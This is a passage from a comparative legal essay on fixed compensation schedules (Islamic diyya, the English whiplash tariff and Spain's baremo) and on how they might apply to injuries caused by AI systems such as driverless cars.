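As in the Frisian schedule, compensation for a head wound rises with its depth. Unlike Kent's schedule, diyya sets the same compensation for a thumb as for a little finger. Umar, the second caliph, is said to have started with unequal amounts: 15 camels for a thumb, 10 each for the next two fingers, 9 for the ring finger and 6 for the little finger. He dropped these amounts when he learned that the Prophet had set 10 camels for every finger. Both schedules total 50 camels for a hand. The equal amounts reflect the value of a thumb less accurately, but they leave less room for dispute.

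For an injury that is not on the list, the judge assesses the compensation, which is called hukuma. In the classical method, the judge imagines the victim as a slave and asks how much the injury would lower the price. If a slave worth 100 dinars would sell for 95 with the scar, the victim gets 5 percent of the full diyya, or five camels. Many jurists added that the award must be less than the fixed amount for losing the body part concerned, so a wounded finger must bring less than a lost one. A modern court could not use slave prices. Under Pakistan's penal code, the judge instead considers medical costs, loss of function and anguish, which is close to how ordinary damages are set.

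The awards for separate injuries are added together. Suppose a delivery robot hits a man, who loses both eyes, one hand and two teeth and has a head wound that exposes the bone. He is owed 100 camels for the eyes, 50 for the hand, 10 for the teeth and 5 for the wound, for a total of 165. Umar reportedly awarded four full diyyas to a man who survived being hit by a stone but lost his hearing, speech, reason and sexual function.

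If the robot's victim dies of these injuries before they heal, the separate payments merge into one diyya of 100 camels. As in the Kentish list, the payment for a death can therefore be less than the payment for injuries. This flaw matters less for deliberate attacks, since a murderer in Islamic law risks execution. But if the company that runs the robot made it brake earlier, so that some people survived with terrible injuries instead of dying, it could owe more. A full diyya in the United Arab Emirates is currently 200,000 dirhams, so the company would owe 330,000 dirhams if this victim survived and 200,000 if he died. A tariff for machines should probably either cap the total for one victim at the payment for a death or make the payment for a death much larger.

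The schools disagree on some entries. If a man who has only one working eye loses it, Malikis and Hanbalis award a full diyya because he is now blind, while Hanafis and Shafi'is award half because the list prices one eye at half. The traditional diyya for a woman's life is half a man's in all four schools, though some jurists have dissented. Hanafis set the diyya for a Jew or Christian equal to a Muslim's, Malikis and Hanbalis set it at half, and Shafi'is set it at a third.

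For women's injuries, Hanafis and Shafi'is halve every entry. Malikis and Hanbalis award a woman the same as a man until the amount reaches a third of a full diyya, and then halve it. Malik's *Muwatta*, an eighth-century law book, records the jurist Rabi'a asking an older authority what a woman gets for her fingers. He was told ten camels for one, twenty for two, thirty for three and twenty for four. Rabi'a asked why she got less as her injury got worse, and the older man replied that it was the established practice. A modern drafter can avoid this drop by applying the lower rate only to the part of the claim above the threshold.

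### Spreading the payment over a group

When a killing is unintended, the aqila, normally the killer's male relatives on the father's side, owe the diyya to the victim's heirs and have three years to pay it. The killer usually does not pay alone, and in three of the Sunni schools may pay nothing.

Each relative's share was small. Under the usual Shafi'i rule, a well-off man owed half a dinar a year and a man of moderate means owed a quarter of a dinar. Raising 1,000 dinars over three years would therefore take about 667 well-off relatives paying 1.5 dinars each. When the kin were too few or too poor, the public treasury paid the rest.

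The aqila paid nothing for deliberate killings, and it was not bound when the killer confessed or agreed to a settlement, which stopped people from creating debts for their relatives by confessing. The schools set different thresholds for the aqila's liability. Malikis and Hanbalis left the injurer to pay anything below a third of a diyya, and Hanafis anything below a twentieth, while Shafi'is passed even small sums to the group.

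Umar had set up payroll registers for the army, and the Hanafis treated soldiers on the same register as one another's aqila, the group that shares liability for diyya, even if they were not related. Each soldier's share was deducted from his pay. The Hanafis reasoned that the duty rests on mutual support, and that in a garrison town a man's comrades supported him more than his cousins did.

Courts today often order the individual to pay. The National's *Blood money in the UAE* (2022) describes an Emirati woman who owed 200,000 dirhams for a death. Her husband called a radio program to say they could not afford it and she would have to stay in prison. The ruler of Sharjah happened to be listening and paid.

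### A body with no known killer

Qasama is a procedure of fifty oaths, used when a body shows signs of violence and nobody knows who is responsible. It goes back to the death of a Muslim named Abdullah ibn Sahl at Khaybar, a Jewish settlement in Arabia. The Prophet invited the dead man's relatives to swear fifty oaths against a suspect. They refused because they had not seen the killing, and they would not accept oaths of innocence from the people of Khaybar either. The Prophet then paid them a hundred camels so that the death would not go uncompensated.

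The schools drew different rules from this. For the Hanafis, fifty men from the quarter where the body lay each swear that they did not kill the victim and do not know who did. The oaths spare them from retribution, but the quarter must still pay the diyya. In the other three schools, the victim's relatives need grounds to suspect a particular person or group, and they normally swear first. If they swear, they win diyya or, for Malikis and Hanbalis, possibly the killer's execution. If they decline and the accused swears instead, the accused goes free.

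The Hanafi version resembles the Norman murdrum, except that all the money goes to the family. It rests on the duty of those who control a place to keep it safe. Nobody in particular has that duty on a public highway or in a main mosque, so the treasury pays. Many jurists hold that the treasury also pays when someone dies in the crush of a crowd. Iran's penal code has the same rule for crowd deaths and for killings where the killer cannot be identified.

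If nobody can trace an AI injury to a developer, the Hanafi approach would make whoever controlled the place where it happened pay. For example, a hospital would pay if one of its several diagnostic programs caused a death and nobody could tell which. This is easier to administer than a levy on every AI company, but it fails when the harm has no obvious location, as with an anonymous voice clone used in a fraud.

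### The sums in force today

| Country | Full diyya for an unintended killing | How the sum changes | Women | Non-Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 16 billion rials for the year to March 2026; reportedly 21 billion since | The head of the judiciary resets it every year | Half, but a state fund makes up the difference | Equal for Christians, Jews and Zoroastrians |
| Saudi Arabia | 300,000 riyals, set in 2011 | By occasional official decision | Half | Traditionally half for Jews and Christians, much less for others |
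| UAE | 200,000 dirhams | By Cabinet decision | Equal | No separate sum |
| Pakistan | At least 19,352,390 rupees | Every year, with the price of silver | No separate sum | No separate sum |

The UAE figure of 200,000 dirhams comes from Article 30 of the UAE Government's *Federal Law by Decree of 2021 Promulgating the Crimes and Penalties Law* (2021), which applies it to "a male or female". A 2019 decree had already set the same amount. In a judgment published by the UAE Ministry of Justice (2020), the court used that decree to replace awards of 100,000 dirhams for each of two victims with 200,000 each. The UAE sum is worth about $54,000, and the Saudi sum about $80,000. The Saudi figures are the least certain in the table because they rest on a 2011 decision widely reported at the time and on what Saudi courts have usually awarded.

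UAE courts sometimes depart from the classical fractions for injuries. According to Dajani in *Know the Law*, a medical expert estimates the percentage of disability in the injured body part, and the court awards that percentage of 200,000 dirhams. The award is 100,000 dirhams for a leg with 50 percent disability and 200,000, twice the classical amount, for a completely disabled leg.

Pakistan ties diyya to the value of 30,630 grams of silver, about the weight of the Hanafis' 10,000 dirhams. Pakistan's Finance Division (2025) set the sum at 9,828,670 rupees for the year that began in July 2025. The Express Tribune's *Govt almost doubles diyat amount* (2026) reports 19,352,390 rupees for the following year, a rise of 97 percent. Dawn's *Diyat up by 20 per cent, provident fund returns slashed* (2024) gives 4,318,524 rupees as the figure before the 2023 increase, so the sum has more than quadrupled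 in four years. Tying diyya to silver has protected heirs against inflation, but the amount owed for a death can now double because the price of silver rises, and an insurer that set its premiums in 2025 would have collected far too little.

It also matters which year's figure applies. If a driver killed someone in June 2026 and the court ruled in August, the figures for the two dates would differ by 9.5 million rupees. *دیت کی رقم کا تعین کس وقت ہوگا؟* (Abbasi, 2026) reported in August that Pakistan's Supreme Court intended to settle the question. An AI tariff that rises every year would need a rule on this from the start, particularly since a defect can take years to be discovered.

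Iran's judiciary sets a new diyya amount each spring. Nouraei & M. Mostafavi Law Offices' *Amount of Diya (Blood Money) Set for the Current Iranian Year* (2021) lists it as 4.8 billion rials for 2021, and the firm's *Diya (blood money) applicable in the current Iranian year 1404* (2025) quotes a decree setting it at 16 billion. The amount is a third higher for deaths in the four sacred months of the Islamic calendar.

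The only figure for the current year comes from a campaign group. Iran Human Rights' *Azad Shushtari Hanged for Inability to Pay Bloody Money in Murder Case* (2026) puts the sum at 21 billion rials, or about €10,700, for a Muslim man and half that for a Muslim woman, and calls this a 75 percent increase. From the previous year's 16 billion, the increase would be 31 percent. The group may have used the previous year's sacred-month rate by mistake, since 16 billion plus the extra third is 21.3 billion.

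### Recovering more than the diyya

Diyya can be a floor, a ceiling or an exclusive sum, depending on the country, and the UAE changed its rule in 2026. The UAE's old civil code barred victims from collecting both diyya and ordinary compensation for the same injury unless the parties agreed otherwise, according to the University of York's *The liability of robotic and autonomous systems* (2020). In practice, diyya could work as a cap, but some courts awarded more, according to *UAE Civil Code reform*, a bulletin for insurers from the law firm Kennedys.

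The new code, the *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025), came into force on 1 June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Examining the New UAE Civil Code* (2026). Article 259 lets a court add compensation for material and moral harm that the diyya or arsh does not cover, if the injured party asks for it. The UAE Government (2026) presents this as a move to full reparation. Kennedys expects claims for lost earnings, care costs and distress. It also expects higher premiums, and uncertainty while the courts work out how much to add.

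The reform makes diyya a floor, so heirs still get 200,000 dirhams without having to argue about what the life was worth. But a family with a serious financial loss will now bring in actuaries and medical experts, and those cases are the expensive ones, so the reform loses some of the benefit of a fixed tariff. It is probably still worthwhile, because 200,000 dirhams would not support a young family for long.

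Pakistan's sum is also a minimum, and the court considers the finances of both the convict and the heirs when setting the actual amount. Saudi Arabia's 2023 civil code leaves compensation for the injury itself to the Islamic schedule, and its wording seems to allow claims for other losses. Iran's criminal procedure code is stricter and rules out separate payments for moral harm and lost profits where diyya is due.

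Deliberate killing works differently, because the victim's family can demand execution and then name a price for sparing the killer. Azad Shushtari's family raised 40 billion rials, nearly twice the annual figure reported by Iran Human Rights, but the victim's family wanted 60 billion. Iran hanged Shushtari in June 2026. The official sum has little effect on such negotiations. The threat of execution would not normally be available against an AI company whose product killed someone by accident.

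### Which old case does an AI system resemble?

Islamic jurists distinguish between people who cause harm directly and those who cause it indirectly. Someone who causes harm directly must pay even without fault, while someone who causes it indirectly generally pays only if they did something wrong, such as digging a pit in a public road. When both contribute to an injury, the person who caused it directly usually pays. This rule is hard to apply to AI injuries because the most direct cause is often a machine.

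In *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence*, Farhan (2025) asks who owes the diyya when a self-driving car kills someone, and who owes the expiation, a personal religious duty that can mean fasting for two months. Farhan is a mufti, but this is a signed article on the website of Jordan's fatwa department, not a formal fatwa.

Farhan answers with two classical cases. If one person throws another from a height and a third cuts the falling victim in two with a sword, the swordsman is liable. If the victim lands in deep water and a whale swallows him, the thrower is liable, because a whale cannot owe anything. Farhan compares an AI system to the whale because neither has legal capacity, so liability falls on the human who set events in motion.

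But Farhan also cites the maxim that injuries caused by animals carry no liability unless a person, such as a rider or driver, brought them about. A driverless car has neither, so this maxim could leave the family with nothing. Farhan does not resolve the conflict, but turns to Jordan's civil code, under which anyone who harms another must pay, and concludes that compensation is unproblematic and falls on "the operator or the programmer". These are often different companies, and the lawsuit would mostly be about which one must pay.

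*Autonomous Vehicles and Tortious Liability* (Omoola, 2018) sets out the animal rules in more detail. Hanafis excuse the owner of an animal that breaks loose, by day or night. Most other jurists excuse the owner only if he was not negligent. Anyone who accompanies an animal pays for what it tramples, even if he has only hired, borrowed or stolen it. Under a saying of the Prophet, a person who leaves an animal in a public road or market is also liable if it tramples someone.

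The last rule seems the best match for a robotaxi company, which deliberately puts its cars on public roads. Under another rule, found in the Hanafi and Maliki schools, the owner of a dangerous animal is liable after ignoring a neighbor's warning. Omoola classes military drones as dangerous animals and self-driving cars as domestic animals. The rule would make more sense for any system with a known fault, because a developer that leaves the system running after receiving reports of the fault is in much the same position as the warned owner.

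The comparison does not hold for design. An ox's owner did not decide how it would react to a child in the road, and classical law had no reason to ask about the breeder, but a car manufacturer's design choices may fully explain an accident. Omoola therefore adds liability for defective products, but also accepts that a legislature might shield manufacturers to encourage innovation. In that case, victims could be paid through takaful, a cooperative form of insurance that many Muslims prefer to commercial insurance, and buyers of autonomous cars would have to take part.

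*Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, the Al-Azhar study, also compares AI with dependants, such as children, who can cause harm without full legal capacity. It treats today's AI systems as tools and extends liability to manufacturers, programmers, owners and users where the usual elements of liability are present. It finds no obstacle in Islamic law to giving AI a limited legal capacity or "financial personality" in the future.

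The comparison with children could help defendants. In classical law a child owes compensation from their own property for what they break, but an AI system has no property unless a legislature makes somebody fund it. A financial personality for AI would therefore be worth little to victims without a required minimum of assets or insurance. It could even hurt them, if it let the developer argue that victims could collect only from the software's own assets. Developers could also benefit if they were treated like the supervisor of a minor in the new UAE code, who escapes liability by proving either proper care or that the harm would have happened anyway.

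Statutes offer a simpler route by making the person in charge of a thing liable for the harm it causes. *Civil Liability for Damages Caused by Autonomous Decisions of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) compares Saudi, French and European Union law and finds that fault-based liability is not enough when no human made a clear error. It treats custodian liability, found in Article 132 of the Saudi civil code and Article 1242 of the French one, as the best of the traditional options. Deciding who the custodian is can be difficult when, for example, a hospital has a diagnostic program on its computers but the vendor can change how the program behaves overnight.

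The study treats the European Union's revised product liability directive, which now covers software, as a complement. It proposes a Saudi law with six parts: risk classes for AI systems, joint liability among the companies involved, a presumption of causation that defendants can rebut, transparency duties, compulsory insurance for high-risk systems, and a supplementary compensation fund. These concern who pays and what the victim has to prove, so the amount would still have to come from the diyya schedule or a judge.

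### A death caused by a driverless car in the UAE

Suppose that in July 2026 a driverless taxi in the UAE misreads a crossing and kills a pedestrian who did nothing wrong. One company owns the car and runs the service, using another firm's software. The dead man supported his wife and children with 60,000 dirhams a year and would have worked for another fifteen years.

His heirs will want the diyya first. The penal code lists it as a penalty for a misdemeanor, and according to the University of York post, courts would probably put harm by autonomous systems in that class. But a conviction for an unintended crime requires human error, such as negligence or a breach of regulations. The prosecutor has a case if an engineer ignored reports that the software misread crossings, but there may be nobody to convict if everyone was careful. The heirs could argue that the penal code applies Islamic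 law to diyya crimes and that Islamic law requires payment even for a blameless killing, but they would still have to identify the killer.

The civil claim is easier. Under Article 271 of the new code, anyone in control of machinery, or of things that need special care, is liable for the harm they do unless it could not have been prevented. Article 268 presumes that the owner is in control. The taxi company owns the car, so it is liable unless it shows that control had passed to someone else or that the accident was unavoidable. The old version of this rule may not have covered systems that no human controls, according to an earlier post in the same University of York series, and the new version has much the same wording. A court could close this gap by treating the decision to put the car on the road as control. Special legislation takes priority over the code, and Dubai has had its own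 law on autonomous vehicles since 2023.

The family has lost 900,000 dirhams of support, before any discount for early payment. Suppose the court values the family's moral harm, which spouses and close relatives can claim, at 100,000. Adding the diyya of 200,000 brings the total to 1.2 million. The company might reply that Article 259 covers only harm that the diyya does not, so the court should subtract the 200,000 and award 1 million. The courts have had only a few months to consider this question. If no diyya is due because nobody committed a crime, the family can still claim its actual losses of 1 million. Under the old code, a court that treated diyya as exclusive would have awarded only 200,000.

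The taxi company or its motor insurer would pay, and could then try to recover some of the money from the software firm. The court may also divide liability itself. Emirates 24/7's *Doctor to pay 20% diya in pregnant woman's death* reports that the country's top court upheld an order for an emergency doctor to pay 20 percent of a diyya. If the software firm's share were also 20 percent, it would owe 240,000 of the 1.2 million and the taxi company 960,000. The code lets the court make each company liable only for its own share, so the family could lose the 240,000 if the software firm were bankrupt. The family should ask for joint liability, which would let it collect everything from the taxi company.

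### An insurer or industry pool in place of the aqila

The best argument that an insurer could replace the aqila rests on the Hanafi precedent of army registers. If fellow soldiers could take the place of relatives because they supported one another, so could companies that pay into a common fund. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from Muslim countries, accepted this reasoning in a 2005 resolution that allowed cooperative insurance, professional associations and special funds to pay diyya where no kin group exists to do so. Iran already relies on insurers for road deaths, and its insurance law is fairer than the diyya schedule in one respect, because it requires insurers to pay without regard to the victim's sex or religion.

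An insurer would also do the aqila's main job better. It has more money than most families, and a person with few relatives can buy as much cover as anyone else. A pool can also keep paying for harms that appear after a member company has closed. Because diyya is a fixed sum, the total is easy to estimate. A UAE pool that expected a hundred deaths a year would need 20 million dirhams for diyya, before expenses and any extra compensation.

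However, the aqila was meant for a person's rare and honest mistake. A company that operates thousands of self-driving cars knows some of them will kill people, and it earns money from the trips. If competitors shared the compensation, careful companies would subsidize careless ones. Kin in an aqila could restrain a reckless relative. An insurer can charge more for a worse safety record, but a new AI product has no record. Some jurists also reject commercial insurance altogether because the buyer pays for an uncertain event, although takaful, a cooperative form of insurance, mostly meets that objection.

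The old limits on the aqila deal with part of this. A pool could refuse to cover harm that a company knowingly risked, as the kin refused to cover deliberate killing. It could also leave each company to pay its own smaller claims, as the Maliki and Hanbali schools did with offenders, and ignore a member's admission of liability until it had checked the facts. With these limits, and with premiums based on each member's accidents, a pool would be a reasonable replacement for the aqila in cases of road deaths, where claims are frequent enough to price.

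An industry pool would be much weaker against a single software fault that harms many people at once. Ten thousand deaths would cost a UAE pool 2 billion dirhams in diyya alone. Under classical law, the public treasury paid whatever the kin could not, and an industry pool would probably need the same backing for a disaster of that size.

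## Road injuries: the whiplash tariff and driverless cars

Road injuries are probably the easiest harms caused by AI systems to put in a tariff. They are common, doctors know them well, police can usually identify the car, and compulsory insurance means somebody can pay. England and Wales have had a tariff for whiplash since 2021, and Spain has a schedule for nearly all road injuries, but lawmakers wrote both with human drivers in mind.

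### How the whiplash tariff works

Whiplash is an injury to the soft tissue of the neck, back or shoulder, typically from a collision that jerks the head. Before the tariff, lawyers and insurers negotiated its value using past awards and judges' guidelines. Defendants admitted liability in around 90 percent of claims, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Post-implementation review of the Whiplash Reform Programme* (2025). Whiplash is hard to disprove, so insurers often found it cheaper to make an offer before seeing any medical evidence. The government of the day thought that there were too many claims and that each cost too much.

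The *Civil Liability Act 2018* let the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, set fixed sums for whiplash lasting up to two years. The sums cover only pain, suffering and "loss of amenity", meaning lost enjoyment of ordinary life. Claimants must still prove lost wages and expenses separately. A medical expert estimates how long the injury will last, and that estimate determines the payment. The Act bars lawyers and insurers from settling a claim without a medical report.

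The sums below come from the Ministry of Justice's *The whiplash tariff and guidance on minor psychological injuries* (2025). The date of the accident determines which set applies.

| Duration of injury | Accidents from May 2021 | Accidents from 31 May 2025 | From 31 May 2025, with minor psychological injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | £240 | £275 | £300 |
| 3 to 6 months | £495 | £565 | £595 |
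| 6 to 9 months | £840 | £965 | £1,025 |
| 9 to 12 months | £1,320 | £1,510 | £1,595 |
| 12 to 15 months | £2,040 | £2,335 | £2,435 |
| 15 to 18 months | £3,005 | £3,445 | £3,550 |
| 18 to 24 months | £4,215 | £4,830 | £4,975 |

Travel anxiety or lost sleep adds between £25 and £145. The amount depends on how long the neck pain lasts, even if the anxiety lasts longer. Someone with only travel anxiety gets nothing.

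Damages also jump between bands, from £965 for an injury expected to last nine months to £1,510 for one expected to last slightly longer. The Ministry of Justice's *Statutory Review of the Whiplash Injury Regulations 2021* (2024) reports arguments over prognoses that straddle two bands. The spread of prognoses in 2023/24 closely resembled the one before the reform, although some respondents suspected that experts had started to favor 13-month prognoses.

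A court can add up to 20 percent if the injury is exceptionally severe or the claimant's circumstances are exceptional. This raises the maximum for a nine-month injury to £1,158, or £1,230 with a minor psychological injury. Representatives of claimants and defendants complained that "exceptional" was undefined, but the Lord Chancellor left the definition to the courts.

The sums stay the same for about three years at a time. In 2021 the ministry included a margin for expected inflation, but prices rose faster than forecast. The 2025 increase of 14 to 15 percent made up for past inflation and added a new margin. Claimants' representatives had asked for yearly increases, which Iran and Pakistan already apply to diyya. The Lord Chancellor objected that people would delay settling to get the next increase. This objection is weak, because claimants gain nothing by waiting when the accident date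 determines the sum.

### What happened to claims, payments and premiums

The tariff cut the payment for a nine-month whiplash injury by 68 percent, from an average of about £2,600 to £840. In 2023/24 the average settlement for a tariff injury was £778 on the Official Injury Claim portal, the website where people claim for minor road injuries.

The number of claims fell too. Insurers and lawyers put the drop at around 50 percent, and the Ministry of Justice puts it at about 45 percent after counting larger claims that go through a different website. These comparisons are inexact because the older figures include Scotland, where the tariff does not apply. Nobody can say how much of the fall came from the fixed sums, because the government made other changes at the same time. It banned settlements without medical evidence and raised the limit for small claims from £1,000 to £5,000, which moved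 most whiplash cases into a court track where winners generally cannot recover their lawyers' fees.

Fewer claims could mean less fraud or more injured people giving up. The Law Society's *Whiplash reforms have impacted access to justice* argues that the changes discourage people with good claims. It also notes that professionals have represented 89 percent of claimants on a portal meant for people without lawyers. Fixed sums did not make those claims quick. Represented claimants, some of whom were sensibly waiting to see whether they recovered, took 297 days on average to settle in 2023/24, compared with 129 for people who acted alone.

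The government had promised drivers a share of the savings, which it forecast at about £35 a year per policy. Insurers later reported that the Act had lowered premiums by a total of £31 over three years (Legal Futures, *Motor injury claims and OIC activity fall to new low*), an average of about £10 a year. New Law Journal (2025) called the £31 close to the promise, although the £35 forecast was for a single year. Insurance Business' *Understanding the findings of the Treasury's report into the Civil Liability Act* gives a saving of £4 in the first year and £15 in the third.

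Even these figures are uncertain. HM Treasury's *The Civil Liability Act’s effect on motor insurance policyholders* uses data from 30 insurers for April 2020 to March 2023, so the first of the three years ended before the tariff began. The insurers also had to estimate what they would have charged without the Act. A justice minister told Parliament that the report passed on the insurers' information and did not represent the government's view.

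The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members act for claimants, says the reforms failed. In Legal Futures' *Whiplash reforms have “utterly failed”, government told*, it points out that insurers saved £2.2 billion on injury claims while premiums rose by 69 percent. Repairs and replacement cars also became more expensive, so the comparison does not show that insurers kept all the savings. APIL (2025) also commissioned a poll in which only 5 percent of the public thought the tariff sums were fair. Insurers and their lawyers wanted no increase in the tariff, according to Legal Futures' *Whiplash tariff set to rise 15% as Mahmood finally publishes review*.

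### When the victim also has an unlisted injury

Many people who hurt their neck in a crash also hurt a knee or a wrist, and the tariff has no entry for either. A judge values the unlisted injury in the usual way. But the neck injury and the unlisted injury may ruin the same nights' sleep or the same holiday, so adding the two sums can compensate the person twice for the same suffering.

In *Hassam and another v Rabot and another* (2024), the UK Supreme Court settled how to combine tariff damages for whiplash with damages for other injuries. One claimant, Mr Rabot, had a whiplash injury worth £1,390 under the 2021 tariff and other injuries that the trial judge valued at £2,500. The defendants argued that the £1,390 already covered any suffering that both sets of injuries had caused, so Rabot could add only compensation for suffering caused by the other injuries alone. The claimants wanted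 the two amounts added in full, which would have given Rabot £3,890.

The court unanimously rejected both positions. The defendants' method would have required claimants to divide their pain between injuries with unrealistic precision. It could also have left someone with two injuries worse off than someone with only the unlisted one. The claimants' method did not account for double payment.

Under the court's rule, the judge adds the tariff sum to the ordinary damages for the other injuries, then considers how much of the suffering overlaps. Any deduction comes out of the ordinary damages, because the tariff sum is fixed. The total must not be lower than the other injuries would have brought alone. The two test cases worked out like this:

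| | Mr Rabot | Mr Briggs |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff sum for whiplash | £1,390 | £840 |
| Ordinary damages for the other injuries | £2,500 | £3,000 |
| Total before any deduction | £3,890 | £3,840 |
| Deduction for shared suffering | £790 | £340 |
| Final award | £3,100 | £3,500 |
| Lowest total the rule allows | £2,500 | £3,000 |

The trial judge awarded Briggs £2,800, less than the £3,000 his other injuries were worth alone. The Court of Appeal raised the award to £3,500. Many Islamic jurists limited the award for an unlisted wound to less than the listed price of the body part. The English rule instead prevents the low price of a listed injury from reducing the award for an unlisted one.

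The rule is sensible, but it brings back much of the uncertainty that a tariff is supposed to remove. The deduction took 20 percent off Rabot's total and 9 percent off Briggs's, and neither man could have used a formula to predict the figure. The Ministry of Justice heard that many claims had stalled while lawyers waited for the judgment.

A partial tariff also affects which injuries people report. Briggs's whiplash alone was worth £840, and his other injuries raised the award to more than four times that. Insurance Business reports a sharp rise in mixed-injury claims, which has reduced insurers' savings. Some claimants may be exaggerating, but others probably have real injuries, such as a sore knee, that people had no reason to mention when the neck injury alone brought £2,600.

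### Spain's schedule for every road injury

Spain avoids most of these disputes by listing far more injuries. Courts have had to follow its schedule, the baremo, since 1995, and a much more detailed version took effect in 2016 under Law 35/2015. The law has separate tables for deaths, permanent injuries and temporary injuries. Each table separates the harm any victim would suffer, the harm particular to the individual victim, and financial loss.

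Each close relative receives a separate payment for a death. At the 2015 rates, which have since risen with indexation, a parent receives €70,000 for a child aged 30 or younger and €40,000 for an older one. A husband or wife receives €90,000 if the victim was under 67, plus €1,000 for each year of marriage beyond 15. Siblings, children and some close friends also receive set amounts.

For temporary injuries, the baremo pays by the day. The 2015 rates were €30 for an ordinary day of recovery, €52 for a day when the victim could not work or carry on much of normal life, €75 for a typical day in hospital and €100 for one in intensive care. At these rates, a neck injury that keeps someone from normal life for 30 days and takes another 60 to heal would bring €3,360, while the English tariff pays £275 for an injury of about the same length. A tariff can therefore be generous, and England's low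 payments were a political choice.

Permanent injuries receive points out of 100. Each point is worth more when the total is higher and less when the victim is older. If someone has several injuries, the assessor combines them with a formula, where *M* is the higher score and *m* the lower:

Combined score = *M* + (100 − *M*) × *m* / 100

In the Spanish score, a second injury in effect takes away a share of the health that the first one left, so injuries of 30 and 20 points make 44, and two injuries of 50 points make 75. The Kentish and Islamic schedules added injuries together, so the compensation for a survivor's wounds could exceed the compensation for a death. The Spanish score can never pass 100, but the compensation can still exceed the payment for a death, since a survivor may need decades of care.

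The Spanish drafters expected their tables to miss some serious harms, so they let courts raise the personal part of an award by up to 25 percent to cover them, much as an English court can add 20 percent. They also had to deal with lost earnings, which vary far more than pain. In 2000 the Constitutional Court struck down part of the earlier schedule because it capped lost earnings for temporary injuries even when the driver was at fault. The current law uses actuarial tables that take the victim's income into account.

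Because the baremo is more detailed than the English tariff, the two sides' doctors can disagree about the points, and a claimant needs expert help to use the tables. But it is a better model for AI systems that can cause many kinds of bodily injury. Spanish judges already use it as a guide in other fields, including medical negligence, so they could apply it to an injury caused by a surgical robot without new tables.

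### A crash with no careless driver

Suppose a driverless car in Leeds runs into the back of a family car, and a passenger in the family car has neck pain for eight months. The insurer of the driverless car must pay under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, whose first part appears in *Automated vehicles* (2022). The passenger has to show that the driverless car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless.

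After paying, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. This passenger therefore has one obvious party to claim from, and the companies can argue over liability afterwards. In the German robotic-arm injury, by contrast, the six companies involved could each deny responsibility. A public body that is exempt from insurance pays as the car's owner.

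The insurer must also compensate its own customer inside the driverless car, with some exceptions. It owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident happened wholly because they carelessly let the car start driving itself when it was inappropriate to do so. The policy can also exclude a customer's injuries caused by forbidden software changes or by missing a safety update that the customer should have known about. The insurer must still pay a stranger hurt in the same crash, but may then reclaim the money from the customer.

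However, the passenger in Leeds does not seem to fall under the whiplash tariff. The *Civil Liability Act 2018* applies the tariff only where someone else caused the injury by being negligent while using a motor vehicle on a road or in another public place. A software engineer's careless mistake at a desk would not meet that condition. If no person drove carelessly, the passenger can claim ordinary damages.

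If a human driver had caused the same injury, the passenger would get £965 for pain and suffering under the tariff. Before the reform, ordinary damages for an injury lasting slightly longer averaged £2,600. The insurer could save money by showing that its own customer was careless while using the car, since that might bring the claim back under the tariff.

Parliament did adapt other rules to driverless cars. *Automated vehicles* has a section that treats the insurer's liability as a wrongful act when someone dies, so that relatives can claim. It also treats the car's behavior as the insurer's fault when a court reduces damages because the victim was partly to blame. The section does not mention whiplash, probably because the driverless-car law passed five months before the tariff law. A court might read "negligence" broadly enough to cover the car's behavior, but the wording weighs against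 that reading.

Parliament could close the gap by treating the car's mistakes as negligent driving, which would cut the passenger's award by more than half. An AI tariff could avoid the problem by making payment depend on what the system did, not on whether a person was careless. Its drafters should also decide whom it covers. The whiplash tariff covers people in cars, but pedestrians and motorcyclists with the same injury receive ordinary damages whether a person or the car was driving.

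### How often driverless cars injure people

Insurers need to know how many claims to expect as well as how much each will cost. The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

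In its published studies, Waymo divides the number of crashes it must report to federal regulators by the miles its cars drove. It compares this rate with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive. It also raises the human rate, because people do not report every injury crash to the police. Earlier studies assumed that 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from police records. If the latest analysis makes the same assumption, removing it would shrink the 82 percent reduction to about 74 percent.

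Waymo does this analysis itself, though it publishes its data and methods. Human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo also chooses which cities it enters, and its record there may not carry over to icy roads or other companies' cars. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Americans die on the roads at roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of average driving would produce only three or four deaths.

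Crash counts also include collisions in which the robotaxi was blameless, such as when another driver hits it from behind at a red light, so insurance claims are more useful for setting premiums. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with records from the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, both still open, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. Staff of the two companies wrote the study, and two claims are a small sample, but the result fits the larger crash data.

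With a tariff, an insurer could multiply the expected number of claims by known sums and set a fairly reliable premium. The main uncertainty would be the software. A human driver changes little from year to year, but one update can change how every car in a fleet behaves, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's.

### The Tesla verdict and what a schedule would have paid

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The driver had turned on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the parked vehicle.

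In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami valued the losses at $129 million: $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, so the company's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, leaving Tesla to pursue its objections on appeal.

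The driver was supposed to watch the road, so this was not a driverless-car case, and British law would not treat it as one either. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act covers only cars that do not need a person to monitor them, so the victims would have had to rely on the driver's negligence or a defect in the car. They would have received nothing under the whiplash tariff, which covers neither deaths nor people standing at the roadside.

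Other fixed sums do apply to deaths. The comparison below leaves out financial losses and assumes that Benavides had no husband or children.

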